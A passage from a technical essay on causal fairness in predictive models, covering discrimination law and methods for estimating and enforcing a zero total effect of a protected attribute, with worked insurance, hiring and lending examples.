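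The Federal Trade Commission argued that disparate-impact claims exceed its authority and effectively force companies to make decisions based on race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. The second argument resembles the objection to demographic parity in the insurer's case, where closing the gap while still using tickets meant charging by religion. It is weaker against an unnecessary degree requirement, because a company can drop the requirement.

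Where the law prohibits only disparate treatment, it ignores differences through backdoor paths unless someone intended them. Zero total effect also ignores these differences, but it counts effects through mediators, which the law ignores. An employer whose neutral rule penalises something that religion causes may therefore violate the criterion without committing disparate treatment.

### European Union law and a rule for insurers

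EU law prohibits indirect discrimination, which occurs when an apparently neutral rule would put members of a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and its means are appropriate and necessary. The Employment Equality Directive (2000/78/EC) applies this test to religion at work. The Racial Equality Directive (2000/43/EC) applies it to race and ethnic origin at work and in access to goods and services. Neither covers religion in car insurance, though national laws may.

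The test in EU law concerns the disadvantage that a rule creates, whatever caused the protected attribute. Binkyte and colleagues write that a causal effect of zero indicates the absence of discrimination. This is too narrow as a description of EU law, because a gap that arises through a backdoor path can also count as a particular disadvantage.

Discrimination law can protect a person even when changing their own protected attribute would not have changed how they were treated. In *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria* (2015), an electricity company had installed meters at least six metres above the ground in a mainly Roma district, too high for customers to read, but under two metres elsewhere. A shopkeeper in the district who was not Roma complained. Changing her ethnicity would not have lowered her meter, but the EU's Court of Justice held that the prohibition of ethnic discrimination could protect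 her too. It left the Bulgarian court to decide whether discrimination had occurred.

In the *Test-Achats* judgment of 2011, the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had allowed insurers to charge men and women different premiums. Under the European Commission's guidelines on the judgment, insurers may still use factors that correlate with sex, provided they are true risk factors in their own right. Car insurers may consider engine size, even if men tend to drive more powerful cars, but not the driver's height or weight.

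This rule and zero total effect allow different predictions. If sex influences which car people buy, a price based on engine size can violate zero total effect, but the guidelines permit it. The caution questionnaire satisfies zero total effect, but an equivalent rule for religion would exclude it, because caution is not a risk factor in its own right when only religion affects accidents.

### Questions for each common cause

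Zero total effect permits a prediction to use any common cause. Before relying on that permission, a decision-maker should ask of each common cause C:

1. Does C predict the outcome only by revealing A?
2. Is C relevant to the outcome, and to the purpose of the decision?
3. Is C itself a product of past injustice?

The answers differ between the cases discussed so far:

| Common cause | Predicts only by revealing A? | Relevant? | Product of past injustice? |
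|---|---|---|---|
| Caution, when it prevents accidents | No | Yes | Probably not |
| Caution, when only religion affects accidents | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Education, in hiring | No, if it improves work | If the job needs it | If the group had worse schools |
| Family wealth, in lending | No, if it helps people repay | Yes | If discrimination kept earlier generations poor |

To check whether C only reveals A, one can compare people with the same value of A. In the questionnaire example, caution adds nothing once we know someone's religion, so anyone who objects to religious pricing should exclude caution too.

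The comparison can mislead if A has several causes, because A is then a collider. Suppose people become religious either because they are cautious or because they grew up in a religious region. Among followers, incautious people are then more likely to come from that region. If its roads are dangerous, caution will predict fewer accidents among followers even if it prevents none. The analyst would also have to compare people from the same region.

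To treat C as relevant, the decision-maker should be able to explain how it affects the outcome, as caution affects driving, and why the decision should take it into account. A correlation between C and the outcome is not enough. If another feature would serve the purpose equally well and leave a smaller gap, using C is hard to justify.

The graph does not show whether C is a product of injustice, because that depends on history. The arrows from family wealth to race and credit are the same whether the family lost its wealth through bad luck or discrimination.

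The hardest case is a common cause that is both relevant and a product of injustice, such as family wealth in lending. Using it would disadvantage people again for a wrong done to their families, but ignoring it would not make anyone better able to repay. A lender can treat C as protected, along with A, and accept less accurate predictions, or use C and leave the remedy to others. Silva discusses a similar dilemma about applicants who face prejudice and suggests spreading the risk, for example through public or charitable funds or tax incentives for banks. Banks could then lend to people whom injustice has made riskier borrowers, without those borrowers bearing the whole cost of a default.

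## How to estimate the total effect from data

An auditor may be able to show that a total effect is zero without any data, using only a list of the prediction's inputs.

### Start with the inputs

The auditor checks whether changing A could have changed any of the inputs. If it could not, and A itself is not an input, the total effect is zero, because an intervention on A affects only A's descendants. Zuo and colleagues prove this in their first lemma. The result holds even if nobody has recorded the common causes, so an auditor can clear the insurer, which uses only tickets, without measuring anyone's personality.

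But this argument fails if the auditor is wrong about any input. For example, if police officers are quicker to ticket drivers who wear religious dress, religion influences tickets. An input that another company calculates, such as a credit score, may also carry effects of A that the insurer doesn't know about.

If an input descends from A, the total effect may still be zero because effects can cancel, as in the red-car formula. The auditor then has to estimate the total effect, as they do when the company keeps its inputs secret.

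### Adjusting for common causes

Suppose C contains all the common causes of A and R. We can split the population by C:

P(R = r | do(A = a)) = Σ P(R = r | do(A = a), C = c) × P(C = c | do(A = a))

Setting A does not change C, so the last factor is simply P(C = c). Among people with the same C, no backdoor path is open, so setting A and observing A give the same distribution of R. Together these two steps give the backdoor adjustment formula:

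P(R = r | do(A = a)) = Σ P(R = r | A = a, C = c) × P(C = c)

The right side contains no interventions, so we can estimate it from records. For the insurer, half of all drivers are cautious, and the calculation is:

Everyone follows the religion: 0.5 × 40/400 + 0.5 × 50/100 = 0.30  
Nobody follows it: 0.5 × 10/100 + 0.5 × 200/400 = 0.30

The total effect is zero. A raw comparison of the groups instead weights the same four rates by how common caution is within each group, which gives 18 and 42 percent.

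Weighting individual people gives the same result. Since 80 percent of cautious drivers follow the religion, each cautious follower stands for 1/0.8 = 1.25 cautious drivers. Only 20 percent of incautious drivers follow it, so each incautious follower stands for 1/0.2 = 5 incautious drivers. The 40 cautious followers with tickets count as 50 people and the 50 incautious followers with tickets count as 250, which makes 300 out of 1,000.

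The formula relies on four assumptions:

1. C blocks every backdoor path from A to R.
2. C contains no descendants of A.
3. Every value of A occurs at every level of C (overlap).
4. The sample represents the population in question, without selection.

C can satisfy the first assumption without containing the common causes themselves. Tickets also block the path from religion through personality to premiums, because premiums depend only on tickets. Thirty percent of drivers have a ticket, and all of those drivers pay the high premium, so adjusting for tickets again gives 30 percent for both settings of religion. For the prejudiced insurer, the same adjustment recovers the total effect of 14 percentage points. Adjusting for tickets would not be enough to estimate the effect of religion on accidents, because personality also affects accidents in other ways.

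Adjusting for a poor measure of a common cause only partly blocks the path through that cause. Suppose the auditor replaces tickets with a questionnaire about caution that misclassifies 20 percent of drivers at random. Adjusting for the answers gives about 21 percent if everyone followed the religion and 39 percent if nobody did. The estimated total effect is −18 percentage points, which means the adjustment has removed only a quarter of the spurious gap.

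### Why overlap matters

Overlap fails completely in Zhang and Bareinboim's lawsuit, because the records contain no educated believers.

Weak overlap is less obvious and makes estimates unreliable. With the insurer's 1,000 drivers, the adjusted estimate has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way from chance alone. If 99 percent of cautious drivers and 1 percent of the others followed the religion, the records would include only five incautious followers. The rate among those five would have to represent all 500 incautious drivers, and the margin would grow to about 26 points. An estimate near zero would then be weak evidence that the insurer meets the criterion.

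One remedy, which Gaebler and colleagues recommend, is to restrict the analysis to the levels of C where both groups are present. The estimate then applies only to people at those levels, and the total effect could be zero for them but large for everyone else.

If we replace the weights P(C = c) with P(C = c | A = g), the adjustment gives the effect within group g instead of the total effect. In the start-up that prefers young men and older women, the total effect is zero, but the effect among women is 3.5 percentage points.

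### Adjusting for the wrong variables

Adjusting for more variables can make an estimate of the total effect worse. In one of Plečko and Bareinboim's models of the Berkeley admissions, men have a 14-point advantage that runs entirely through their choice of department. The total effect is therefore 14 points, but comparing men and women who applied to the same department gives a difference of zero. Binkyte and colleagues explain that such a comparison measures only the direct path. It is useful for studying that path, but it does not test for zero total effect.

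Adjusting for a collider can make an effect appear where there is none. Binkyte and colleagues give the example of membership in a labour union, which depends both on a person's politics and on whether an employer has hired them. Suppose there are 400 applicants, half of them liberal and half conservative, and the employer hires half of each group. Suppose also that the chance of joining a union is 80 percent for liberals who were hired and 60 percent for those who were not, and 60 percent for conservatives who were hired and 20 percent for those who were not.

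| | Conservatives | Liberals |
|---|---|---|
| Hired, all applicants | 100 of 200 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Hired, union members | 60 of 80 (75%) | 80 of 140 (57%) |
| Hired, non-members | 40 of 120 (33%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |
| Hired, after adjusting for membership | 56% | 46% |

An auditor who adjusted for membership would report a 10-point penalty for liberals at an employer that ignores politics.

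Timing helps to avoid both mistakes, because a variable whose value was fixed before A cannot be an effect of A. But which variables were fixed before A depends on what A means, as in Gaebler and colleagues' study of prosecutors. An auditor may adjust for the details in an arrest report when studying how the prosecutor's perception of race affects charging, but not when studying the effect of the officer's perception.

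### Changing only the attribute or the name

A common test runs the same record through a model twice, changing only the protected attribute A. The average difference between the two predictions is the total effect of A if A affects none of the other inputs, but otherwise it is only a direct effect.

The error can go in either direction. In the red-car example, the formula R = 5M − 10A, where M measures car choice, fails the test even though the total effect of race is zero. An insurer that charged 5M would pass because race is not an input, but the total effect of race would be 10.

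Changing the name on a file, like changing the race stated in an arrest report, measures only how the reader reacts. This is at most a direct effect, so a result of zero does not establish that the total effect is zero.

### Estimating the direct, indirect and backdoor parts

An auditor who finds a gap will usually want to know where it comes from. Zhang and Bareinboim give formulas for three parts of the gap between A = 1 and A = 0. They hold in the standard fairness model when there are no hidden common causes apart from those linking A and C. For a yes-or-no prediction, the parts are:

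Backdoor: Σ P(R = 1 | A = 0, m, c) × P(m | A = 0, c) × [P(c | A = 1) − P(c | A = 0)]

Indirect: Σ P(R = 1 | A = 0, m, c) × [P(m | A = 1, c) − P(m | A = 0, c)] × P(c | A = 1)

Direct: Σ [P(R = 1 | A = 1, m, c) − P(R = 1 | A = 0, m, c)] × P(m | A = 1, c) × P(c | A = 1)

The sums run over every combination of m and c. Each formula changes one thing. We start with the people who have A = 0 and first give them the other group's common causes, then the other group's mediators, and finally the other group's treatment by the formula for R. After the third step we have arrived at the people with A = 1, so the three parts must add up to the gap. (Zhang and Bareinboim define the direct part in the opposite direction, from 1 to 0, and subtract it.)

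For an example with a mediator, suppose the religion forbids alcohol and thereby halves its followers' chance of a ticket, from 10 to 5 percent for cautious drivers and from 50 to 25 percent for others. The insurer is again prejudiced and charges the high premium to 20 percent of followers without tickets. Now 27.2 percent of followers pay the high premium, compared with 42 percent of non-followers:

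| Part of the gap | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor (caution) | 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.2) + 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.8) | −0.240 |
| Indirect (alcohol and tickets) | (0.05 − 0.10) × 0.8 + (0.25 − 0.50) × 0.2 | −0.090 |
| Direct (prejudice) | 0.2 × 0.91 | 0.182 |
| Observed gap | 0.272 − 0.420 | −0.148 |

The 0.91 is the share of followers without a ticket. The direct and indirect effects of religion together make followers 9.2 percentage points more likely to pay the high premium.

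The total effect uses the same ingredients, but weights them by how common caution is among all drivers:

P(R = 1 | do(A = a)) = Σ P(R = 1 | A = a, m, c) × P(m | A = a, c) × P(c)

This gives 32 percent if everyone follows the religion and 30 percent if nobody does, a total effect of 2 points. The effect is small because the alcohol rule would prevent many tickets among non-followers, most of whom are incautious. An auditor with a tolerance of 2 points would pass this insurer, even though prejudice adds 18 points for its religious customers.

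If all the relationships are linear, regression coefficients are enough. The direct part is the coefficient of A in a regression of R on A, M and C. The indirect part multiplies the effect of A on M by the effect of M on R. The backdoor part multiplies the average difference in C between the groups by the effect of C on R, including its effect through M. (Zhang and Bareinboim write this difference as the coefficient from regressing A on C. It should come from regressing C on A, and the two agree only if A and C have the same variance.)

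An organisation can also use the parts to estimate how much of a gap a reform would remove. In a simulation by Zhang and Bareinboim, the gap is 0.352. They calculate that 0.277 would remain if the organisation shut off the direct path, 0.306 if it shut off the indirect path and 0.121 if it shut off the backdoor path. Shutting off the backdoor path would therefore narrow the gap most, but zero total effect would not require it.

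### Bounds without assumptions

Often an auditor suspects an unrecorded common cause and doesn't know the inputs well enough to rule out an effect. The data then cannot determine the total effect, but they still limit the values it can take.

Suppose we have only religion and premiums for the original insurer. To find the share who would pay the high premium if everyone followed the religion, we need two rates:

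P(R = 1 | do(A = 1)) = P(R = 1 | A = 1) × P(A = 1) + P(R(1) = 1 | A = 0) × P(A = 0)

The first rate is the 18 percent of followers who pay it now. The second is the rate at which non-followers would pay if they were followers, which we never observe, but it must lie between 0 and 1. Half of all drivers are followers, so the result lies between 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.09 and 0.09 + 0.5 = 0.59. By the same reasoning, the share if nobody followed the religion lies between 0.42 × 0.5 = 0.21 and 0.71. The total effect is therefore at least

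0.09 − 0.71 = −0.62

and at most

0.59 − 0.21 = 0.38

The economist Charles Manski published bounds of this kind in 1990. For a yes-or-no attribute and prediction, they are always 1 apart and never exclude zero. They can rule out some large effects, such as the religion raising the share paying the high premium by 50 percentage points, but they cannot show whether a prediction meets the criterion.

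### Tighter bounds from a causal graph

The auditor has to make assumptions to narrow the range, and *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* uses those implied by the missing arrows in a causal graph. An algorithm first searches for graphs that are compatible with the data, allowing for hidden common causes, and the analyst discards those that make no sense. For each remaining graph, the method draws thousands of models that could have produced the data and calculates the fairness measure in each. The reported interval covers the middle 95 percent of the results.

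Hidden causes could take any form, but the paper proves that it is enough to consider those with a limited number of possible values. For example, if four yes-or-no variables share hidden causes, a hidden cause with 2⁴ + 1 = 17 possible values can reproduce any pattern in the data together with any possible value of the measure. In a simulation with 50,000 records, the intervals for the direct, indirect and backdoor parts all contained the true values.

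The paper's main real example is the COMPAS risk score. African-American defendants were 25.4 percentage points more likely than others to get a high score, and the interval for the backdoor part of this difference runs from 23.5 to 27.7 points. The interval is narrow for an analysis that allows hidden causes, mostly because the paper's graph contains no directed path from race to the score. The total effect of race is therefore zero before the sampling begins. In Plečko and Bareinboim's graph for the same score, race can influence criminal records, so an auditor who used that graph could not draw this conclusion.

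When the graph leaves more open, the intervals are much wider. For age, the backdoor part could be anywhere from −26 to 32 points.

The 95 percent also depends partly on the starting assumptions about hidden causes, because many different models fit the data equally well and those assumptions affect how often the method draws each one. More data would not remove that influence. The paper suggests using the smallest and largest results if the auditor wants the worst case. This is safer when claiming that a prediction meets the criterion.

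### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

In a sensitivity analysis, the auditor assumes a strength for the hidden cause, works out which effects are then possible, and repeats this for other strengths. Someone who knows the field then judges which strengths are plausible. *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to Jerome Cornfield's work on smoking and lung cancer.

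*Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) measures the strength of hidden confounding by a number Γ ≥ 1. Among people with the same recorded common causes, learning someone's hidden characteristics changes the odds that they have a given value of A by at most a factor of Γ. If Γ = 1, the hidden characteristics are unrelated to A among these people. In the insurer's case, the odds that a driver follows the religion are 1 to 1 overall and 4 to 1 among cautious drivers, so caution has a strength of 4.

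We can apply this limit to the insurer's records of religion and premiums. With Γ = 2, each follower may stand for as few as 0.75 or as many as 1.5 people in a population where everyone follows the religion. The share paying the high premium would then lie between 0.18 × 0.75 = 0.135 and 0.18 × 1.5 = 0.27. The corresponding range if nobody followed the religion is 0.315 to 0.565. (It stops at 0.565 because the 58 percent of non-followers with a low premium must also count for at least 0.75 each.) Subtracting gives the second row of the table, and the other rows follow in the same way:

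| Largest strength allowed (Γ) | Possible total effect |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.24 |
| 2 | −0.43 to −0.045 |
| 2.33 | −0.46 to 0 |
| 4 | −0.53 to 0.19 |
| No limit | −0.62 to 0.38 |

The turning point is 2.33, the ratio of the two groups' rates, 42 and 18 percent. An auditor who is sure that no hidden cause is that strong can conclude that religion lowers premiums. Here that conclusion would be wrong, because caution is a stronger hidden cause. An auditor can choose a plausible value for the strength of a hidden cause by checking how much the recorded causes, such as region, change the odds of following the religion.

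Schröder and colleagues derive bounds like these for the direct, indirect and backdoor parts. When the formula for R is known, only the link between A and the mediators remains uncertain, so the analysis needs a single Γ. They tested three models on simulated data in which a hidden variable influences both the attribute and the outcome:

| Model | Direct part | Indirect part |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only for accuracy | 0.06 to 0.14 | −0.25 to −0.14 |
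| Trained to be fair if nothing is hidden | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.04 to −0.02 |
| Trained to be fair in the worst case | 0.00 to 0.01 | −0.02 to −0.01 |

Allowing for hidden causes helped, but the gain over the second model is uncertain because that model's direct part varied by about 0.05 between training runs.

Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019) study counterfactual fairness with a different kind of hidden cause, one that affects two features. In one example, race influences law students' earlier grades and admission test scores, and something unrecorded also influences both. They build a prediction that is counterfactually fair if nothing is hidden, then allow the unexplained parts of grades and scores to be correlated and measure how much changing a student's race would change the prediction.

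Unfairness rose as soon as the correlation differed from zero, then stayed fairly level for correlations between about 0.1 and 0.9. At every correlation, it was lower than for two ordinary predictions, one that used all the features and one that left out race. However, the researchers scored the ordinary predictions by their distance from the fair one, not by changing anyone's race, which makes the comparison less conclusive.

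A hidden cause of two features does not open a backdoor path from race, so it does not bias an estimate of the total effect, but it does matter for counterfactual fairness and for dividing an effect between the two features. An auditor worried about an endogenous attribute needs an analysis that allows hidden causes of the attribute itself, such as that of Schröder and colleagues.

### When the directions of some arrows are unknown

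So far we have assumed that the auditor knows the graph, apart from hidden causes. Algorithms can learn part of a graph from data, but often cannot determine which way an arrow points. In the questionnaire example, the records look the same whether caution leads people to religion or religion makes them cautious, so the algorithm draws a line without an arrowhead.

Zuo and colleagues work out when such a graph is enough to identify the total effect. If the prediction may use every variable, the total effect is identifiable exactly when no undirected line touches A, so undirected lines between other variables don't matter. For instance, if religion influences both drinking and night driving, we need to know how common each combination of the two is among followers and non-followers, but not whether drinking influences night driving or the reverse.

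A partly directed graph also sorts the other variables into definite descendants of A, possible descendants and definite non-descendants. If a model's inputs are all definite non-descendants, A has no total effect on its predictions, even if some edges at A are undirected. In data on 395 school pupils, Zuo and colleagues found four definite descendants of sex: study time, going out, weekday drinking and weekend drinking. All the other features were definite non-descendants.

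When a line at A has no direction, Zuo and colleagues list every possible graph and average the unfairness across them while training a predictor. The four cases they examined in simulated graphs with ten variables had between two and nine possible graphs each. The average is a reasonable penalty for training but a poor estimate for an audit. For the insurer with the questionnaire, the total effect on the average price is 0 if caution leads to religion and 0.072 if religion leads to caution, so the average, 0.036, is wrong in both cases. An auditor should report both values and look for outside evidence about the direction.

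Their two real datasets do not test the method on endogenous attributes. For the pupils, they assume that nothing causes sex, which lets them use the girls in their test data to represent an intervention that makes everyone female. For a dataset of borrowers, they place age before every other variable.

The method also assumes no hidden common causes, which is a serious limitation when the attribute is endogenous. If the insurer's records contain religion and tickets but not caution, the algorithm will connect religion and tickets with an undirected line. An auditor would probably reject the idea that tickets make people religious and conclude that religion reduces tickets. The estimated total effect would then be −24 percentage points, the whole observed gap, even though the true effect is zero.

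## How to build a prediction with zero total effect

An auditor has to work out the total effect of a finished prediction. The designer chooses the prediction's inputs, formula and training data, and can use any of them to make the total effect zero:

| Procedure | What the designer must know | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Use only features that A does not influence | Which features those are | Discards useful information |
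| Subtract A's effect from the features it influences | The size of each effect, which usually requires records of the common causes | Subtracting the wrong amount creates a new effect |
| Penalise the total effect during training | A causal model detailed enough to simulate interventions | Large effects can remain if they cancel |
| Reweight or repair the training data | A causal graph, or at least which features may pass on an effect of A | The prediction may keep an effect that the data no longer show |

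All four leave differences through backdoor paths in place unless the designer removes them separately.

### Leaving out what the attribute influences

The first procedure, the insurer's, works even if nobody has measured the common causes. Zuo and colleagues tried it on simulated data from random causal graphs with 5 to 30 variables. The total effect was almost zero, but the predictions were much less accurate than those of a model that used every feature.

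How much accuracy is lost depends on how much A influences. In the data on borrowers that Zuo and colleagues used, every other feature could descend from age, so the procedure left nothing to predict with. Zhao, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) report accuracy on two other datasets in *Causal Fairness-Guided Dataset Reweighting using Neural Networks*. On Adult, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, four common types of classifier were right about 82 percent of the time with all the features, and 76 to 79 percent of the time without the features that sex influences. Always guessing the more common income class would be right about 75 percent of the time, so the restriction removed roughly half to four fifths of the features' improvement over that baseline. On the COMPAS data, with race as the attribute, accuracy fell from about 65 percent to between 62 and 63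 percent.

### Subtracting the attribute's effect

A feature that A influences may also carry information unrelated to A. In the red-car example, car choice is M = 2A + U, so subtracting 2A leaves U, which is how aggressively a person drives. The designer has to subtract only the causal effect of A, not everything A predicts. These are the same when A is a root attribute and the sample is unselected, but they differ when A is endogenous, and subtracting everything A predicts then creates a total effect.

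To see this, take a version of the linear model that Loftus and colleagues use to distinguish seeing from setting:

A ← C + noise  
M ← A + 2C + noise

C and the two noise terms are independent, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A could be a score for how religious someone is. Setting A one unit higher raises M by 1. But a regression of M on A gives a slope of 2:

Cov(M, A) / Var(A) = [Var(A) + 2 × Cov(C, A)] / Var(A) = (2 + 2) / 2 = 2

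Half of this slope is due to C, which raises both A and M.

A designer can remove the effect of religion from M by subtracting A, which leaves M − A = 2C + noise. A does not influence this quantity, but the quantity still has a slope of 1 on A because people with a high A tend to have a high C. Subtracting 2A would remove that correlation, but it would also introduce an effect in the opposite direction. Since M − 2A = −A + 2C + noise, setting A one unit higher lowers M − 2A by 1, whereas it raises M by 1.

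The designer can find the right amount by regressing M on A and C, which gives A a coefficient of 1. This requires a good measure of C. If the records contain only a noisy measure of C, equal to C plus an error with a variance of 1, the coefficient of A is 5/3, and subtracting that much leaves a total effect of −2/3.

The example also shows what each requirement costs. Suppose the outcome Y is M plus noise that nothing can predict. The table gives the best linear prediction under each requirement and how much it adds to the average squared error:

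| Requirement | Best prediction | Total effect | Slope on A | Added error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | M | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| No correlation with A | M − 2A | −1 | 0 | 8 |
| Zero total effect | M − A + C | 0 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Zero total effect, using only C | 3C | 0 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Zero total effect and no correlation with A | M − A − 2C | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Predicting 0 for everybody would add 11 to the error. The third prediction adds C back because C is the best available predictor of A that A does not influence. Requiring zero total effect adds little error here because the prediction can still use C freely. Also removing the prediction's correlation with A loses nearly all of the features' predictive value.

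The insurer can make the same mistake as the designer who computed M − 2A. At present, 18 percent of followers and 42 percent of non-followers pay the high premium. To close this gap without excusing anyone, the insurer could charge the high premium to each follower without a ticket with probability 0.293:

0.18 + 0.82 × 0.293 = 0.42

Both groups now pay the high premium equally often. But if we made everyone follow the religion, the 70 percent of drivers without tickets would all face this surcharge, and 50.5 percent of drivers would pay the high premium. If nobody followed it, 30 percent would pay. The correction has created a total effect of 0.70 × 0.293 = 0.205, where there was none before.

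Another weakness of subtraction is that it assumes A has the same effect on everyone. Suppose again that the religion forbids alcohol, so that it lowers the chance of a ticket from 10 to 5 percent for cautious drivers and from 50 to 25 percent for the others. The average effect is −15 percentage points. If the insurer scores each driver by adding 0.15 to a follower's ticket count (0 or 1), the average score would be the same whether everyone or no one followed the religion. But following the religion now raises a cautious driver's expected score by 0.10 and lowers an incautious driver's by 0.10. Since most followers are cautious, the rule penalises the actual followers by an average of 0.06, even though the total effect is zero in the weaker sense of equal averages.

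Zhao and colleagues tested a method from *Counterfactual Fairness* that similarly assumes that background factors add to the effects of recorded causes. In two groups from the Adult dataset, defined by race and country of birth, the effect of sex on income was about 0.125 and 0.127 before the correction and still 0.112 and 0.105 afterwards. Zhao and colleagues think the assumption is probably why so much of the effect remained.

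### Penalising the total effect during training

Instead of correcting each feature, a designer can let the prediction use all of them and penalise the result. Zuo and colleagues train a neural network to minimise:

average prediction error + λ × |difference between the predictions under do(A = a) and do(A = a′)|

λ sets the weight of the penalty on the total effect. Since nobody can observe the interventions, Zuo and colleagues simulate them. They estimate how each variable, or group of variables, depends on its causes, set A to a chosen value, and generate the others in causal order. They then train the network for accuracy on the real records and apply the penalty to its predictions on the simulated ones. The penalty compares the whole distributions of predictions, not just the averages.

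The simulation matters most when A is endogenous. It must draw the common causes from their distribution in the whole population. If the designer compared the real groups instead, they would penalise the observed gap, and the network in the linear example would learn M − 2A.

In that example, the best prediction with a total effect of t, for t between 0 and 1, adds (1 − t)² to the error. With the absolute penalty above, λ = 1 gives a total effect of 0.5 and an added error of 0.25, and λ = 2 gives a total effect of exactly zero and an added error of 1. If the designer squares the difference instead, the total effect shrinks as λ grows but never reaches zero, and even λ = 9 leaves an effect of 0.1.

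Zuo and colleagues found that, on their simulated graphs, raising λ gradually reduced both the total effect and accuracy. At some values, the total effect was about as low as with non-descendants alone, while the error was close to that of the unrestricted model. The results were similar when they learned the graph from the data instead of assuming it. They picked the protected attribute at random from each graph and averaged the results over ten graphs, so the experiment does not show how well the method handles endogenous attributes in particular.

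A network penalised on the total effect can also reach zero through effects that cancel out. *Data Management for Causal Algorithmic Fairness* (Salimi, Howe and Suciu, 2019) gives the example of a college with two departments that choose applicants by their hobbies, which reveal their gender. One department admits 80 percent of its male applicants and 20 percent of its female applicants, and the other does the reverse. Most applicants apply to the department that admits their gender less often, so the college admits 32 percent of men and 32 percent of women. Because gender is a root of the graph, its total effect is the difference between these two rates, which is zero, and the penalty would be zero too. A designer who objects to such a rule has to penalise effects along separate paths or within each department.

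### Reweighting or repairing the training data

Other methods change the data instead of the training procedure. The simplest is to weight the training records using the weights from the section on estimation. In the weighted data, religion is independent of caution, so the gap in premiums between the groups equals the total effect. A designer can then obtain zero total effect by using ordinary software for demographic parity on the weighted records. This method relies on the same assumptions as adjusting for common causes.

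Zhao and colleagues use a more elaborate scheme, which covers endogenous attributes because its causal graph allows some variables to cause the attribute A. One neural network imitates the graph. A second is identical except that it has no arrows into A, and it computes each person's outcome with A set to 1 and to 0. A third network learns to tell the two sets of outcomes apart. The scheme then gives less weight to the records for which the third network's output differs most between the two settings, within a limit on how uneven the weights may be.

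Reweighting the data reduced the measured total effect of sex on income in the Adult data from 0.185 to 0.002, and that of race on reoffending in the COMPAS data from 0.239 to 0.004. Classifiers trained on the reweighted data lost less than one percentage point of accuracy.

These results seem too good, I think because they are effects on the outcome in the reweighted data, not on the classifiers' predictions. Each person's weight depends on their features, not their actual outcome, so weighting does not change how often people with the same features have a high income. A flexible enough classifier would therefore learn the same formula with or without the weights.

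The weights change the makeup of the population. Suppose being male raises the chance of a high income by 30 percentage points for half of all people and makes no difference for the other half. The total effect is 15 points. If we give the first half a weight of 0.5 and the second half a weight of 1.5, the total effect falls to 7.5 points, although the effect on each person is the same. In Adult, older people from Europe or Asia tended to get the highest weights and younger Black people from Caribbean countries the lowest. Zhao and colleagues take this to mean that sex affects the incomes of the second group more. If they are right, the method makes the data look fairer by giving less weight to the people whom sex affects most. A designer who uses it should still test the total effect of the finished prediction in the original population.

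Repairing the data means changing the records. Salimi and colleagues observe that a missing arrow in a causal graph implies that some variables are independent once we condition on others. We can edit a dataset until that independence holds, even though we can't delete the arrow in the world. *CausalPre* (Zheng, Jiang and Tan, 2025) does this without requiring a full causal graph. The designer only specifies which features are admissible, meaning that A may influence the prediction through them. The program then produces new records that roughly preserve the relationships among the features, but in which the outcome depends only on the admissible ones.

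On a US census dataset with 196,130 records and 28 attributes, the repair took less than two minutes. It reduced discrimination by 59 to 77 percent, depending on the classifier, and reduced predictive performance by less than 0.7 percent. But Zheng and colleagues measure discrimination by comparing the groups' odds of a favourable prediction among people with the same admissible features. This measure leaves out any effect of A through an admissible feature, so these figures are weak evidence about the total effect. To obtain zero total effect, the designer would have to exclude every feature that A influences, which means returning to the first procedure and its drawbacks.

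The repair can also leave proxies in place when A is endogenous. In the questionnaire example, where only religion affects accidents, suppose the insurer allows caution as an input but excludes religion. A formula trained on the repaired data would produce exactly the prices in which caution was a proxy for religion.

### Discrimination-free pricing

Actuaries have a remedy for this problem. Lindholm, Richman, Tsanakas and Wüthrich (2022), in *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing*, first predict the outcome with A included, then average the predictions over a fixed distribution of A. For a customer with features c, the price is:

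Σ E[Y | A = a, C = c] × P*(a)

P*(a) is a set of weights that is the same for every customer, such as the share of each group in the population. An insurer that simply leaves A out of its formula ends up with almost the same expression:

E[Y | C = c] = Σ E[Y | A = a, C = c] × P(A = a | C = c)

The only difference is in the weights. When the insurer leaves A out, the weights depend on c, so a feature can affect the price just by revealing A. Fixing the weights prevents this. In the questionnaire example, the accident rate is 0.30 for followers and 0.10 for non-followers, whether or not they are cautious:

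| | Religion left out | Discrimination-free price |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious drivers | 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.26 | 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.20 |
| Other drivers | 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.14 | 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.20 |

Once the proxy is removed, everyone pays 0.20 and the gap between the religions disappears. The insurer needs records of religion to fit the formula, but not to price a new customer.

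If caution does prevent accidents and the insurer can measure it, the method changes nothing, because religion adds no information once we know how cautious someone is. If the insurer sees only tickets, the result lies in between. Leaving religion out gives a predicted accident risk of 26.7 percent for drivers with a ticket and 17.1 percent for the rest. The discrimination-free figures are 25.1 and 18.1 percent. Tickets count for less because they predicted accidents partly by indicating religion, which in turn indicates caution. The gap between the two religions' average prices shrinks from 2.3 to 1.7 percentage points. The average price rises slightly, from 20.0 to 20.2 percent, so the insurer has to scale its premiums down to match its expected claims.

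Discrimination-free pricing does not guarantee zero total effect, because it does nothing about how A influences the features themselves. In the red-car example, the regression that includes race gives R = 5M − 10A, where the second term cancels the effect of race on car choice. If each race makes up half the population, averaging replaces −10A with −5:

R = 5M − 5 = 10A + 5U − 5

Averaging has raised the total effect of race from zero to 10. A designer can both exclude proxies and get zero total effect by fitting the formula with A and features that A does not influence, then averaging over A. This can still go wrong if an unrecorded factor causes both A and the outcome, because comparing people with the same value of A then conditions on a collider, as in the earlier example of drivers from religious regions with dangerous roads.

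### Removing the backdoor part as well

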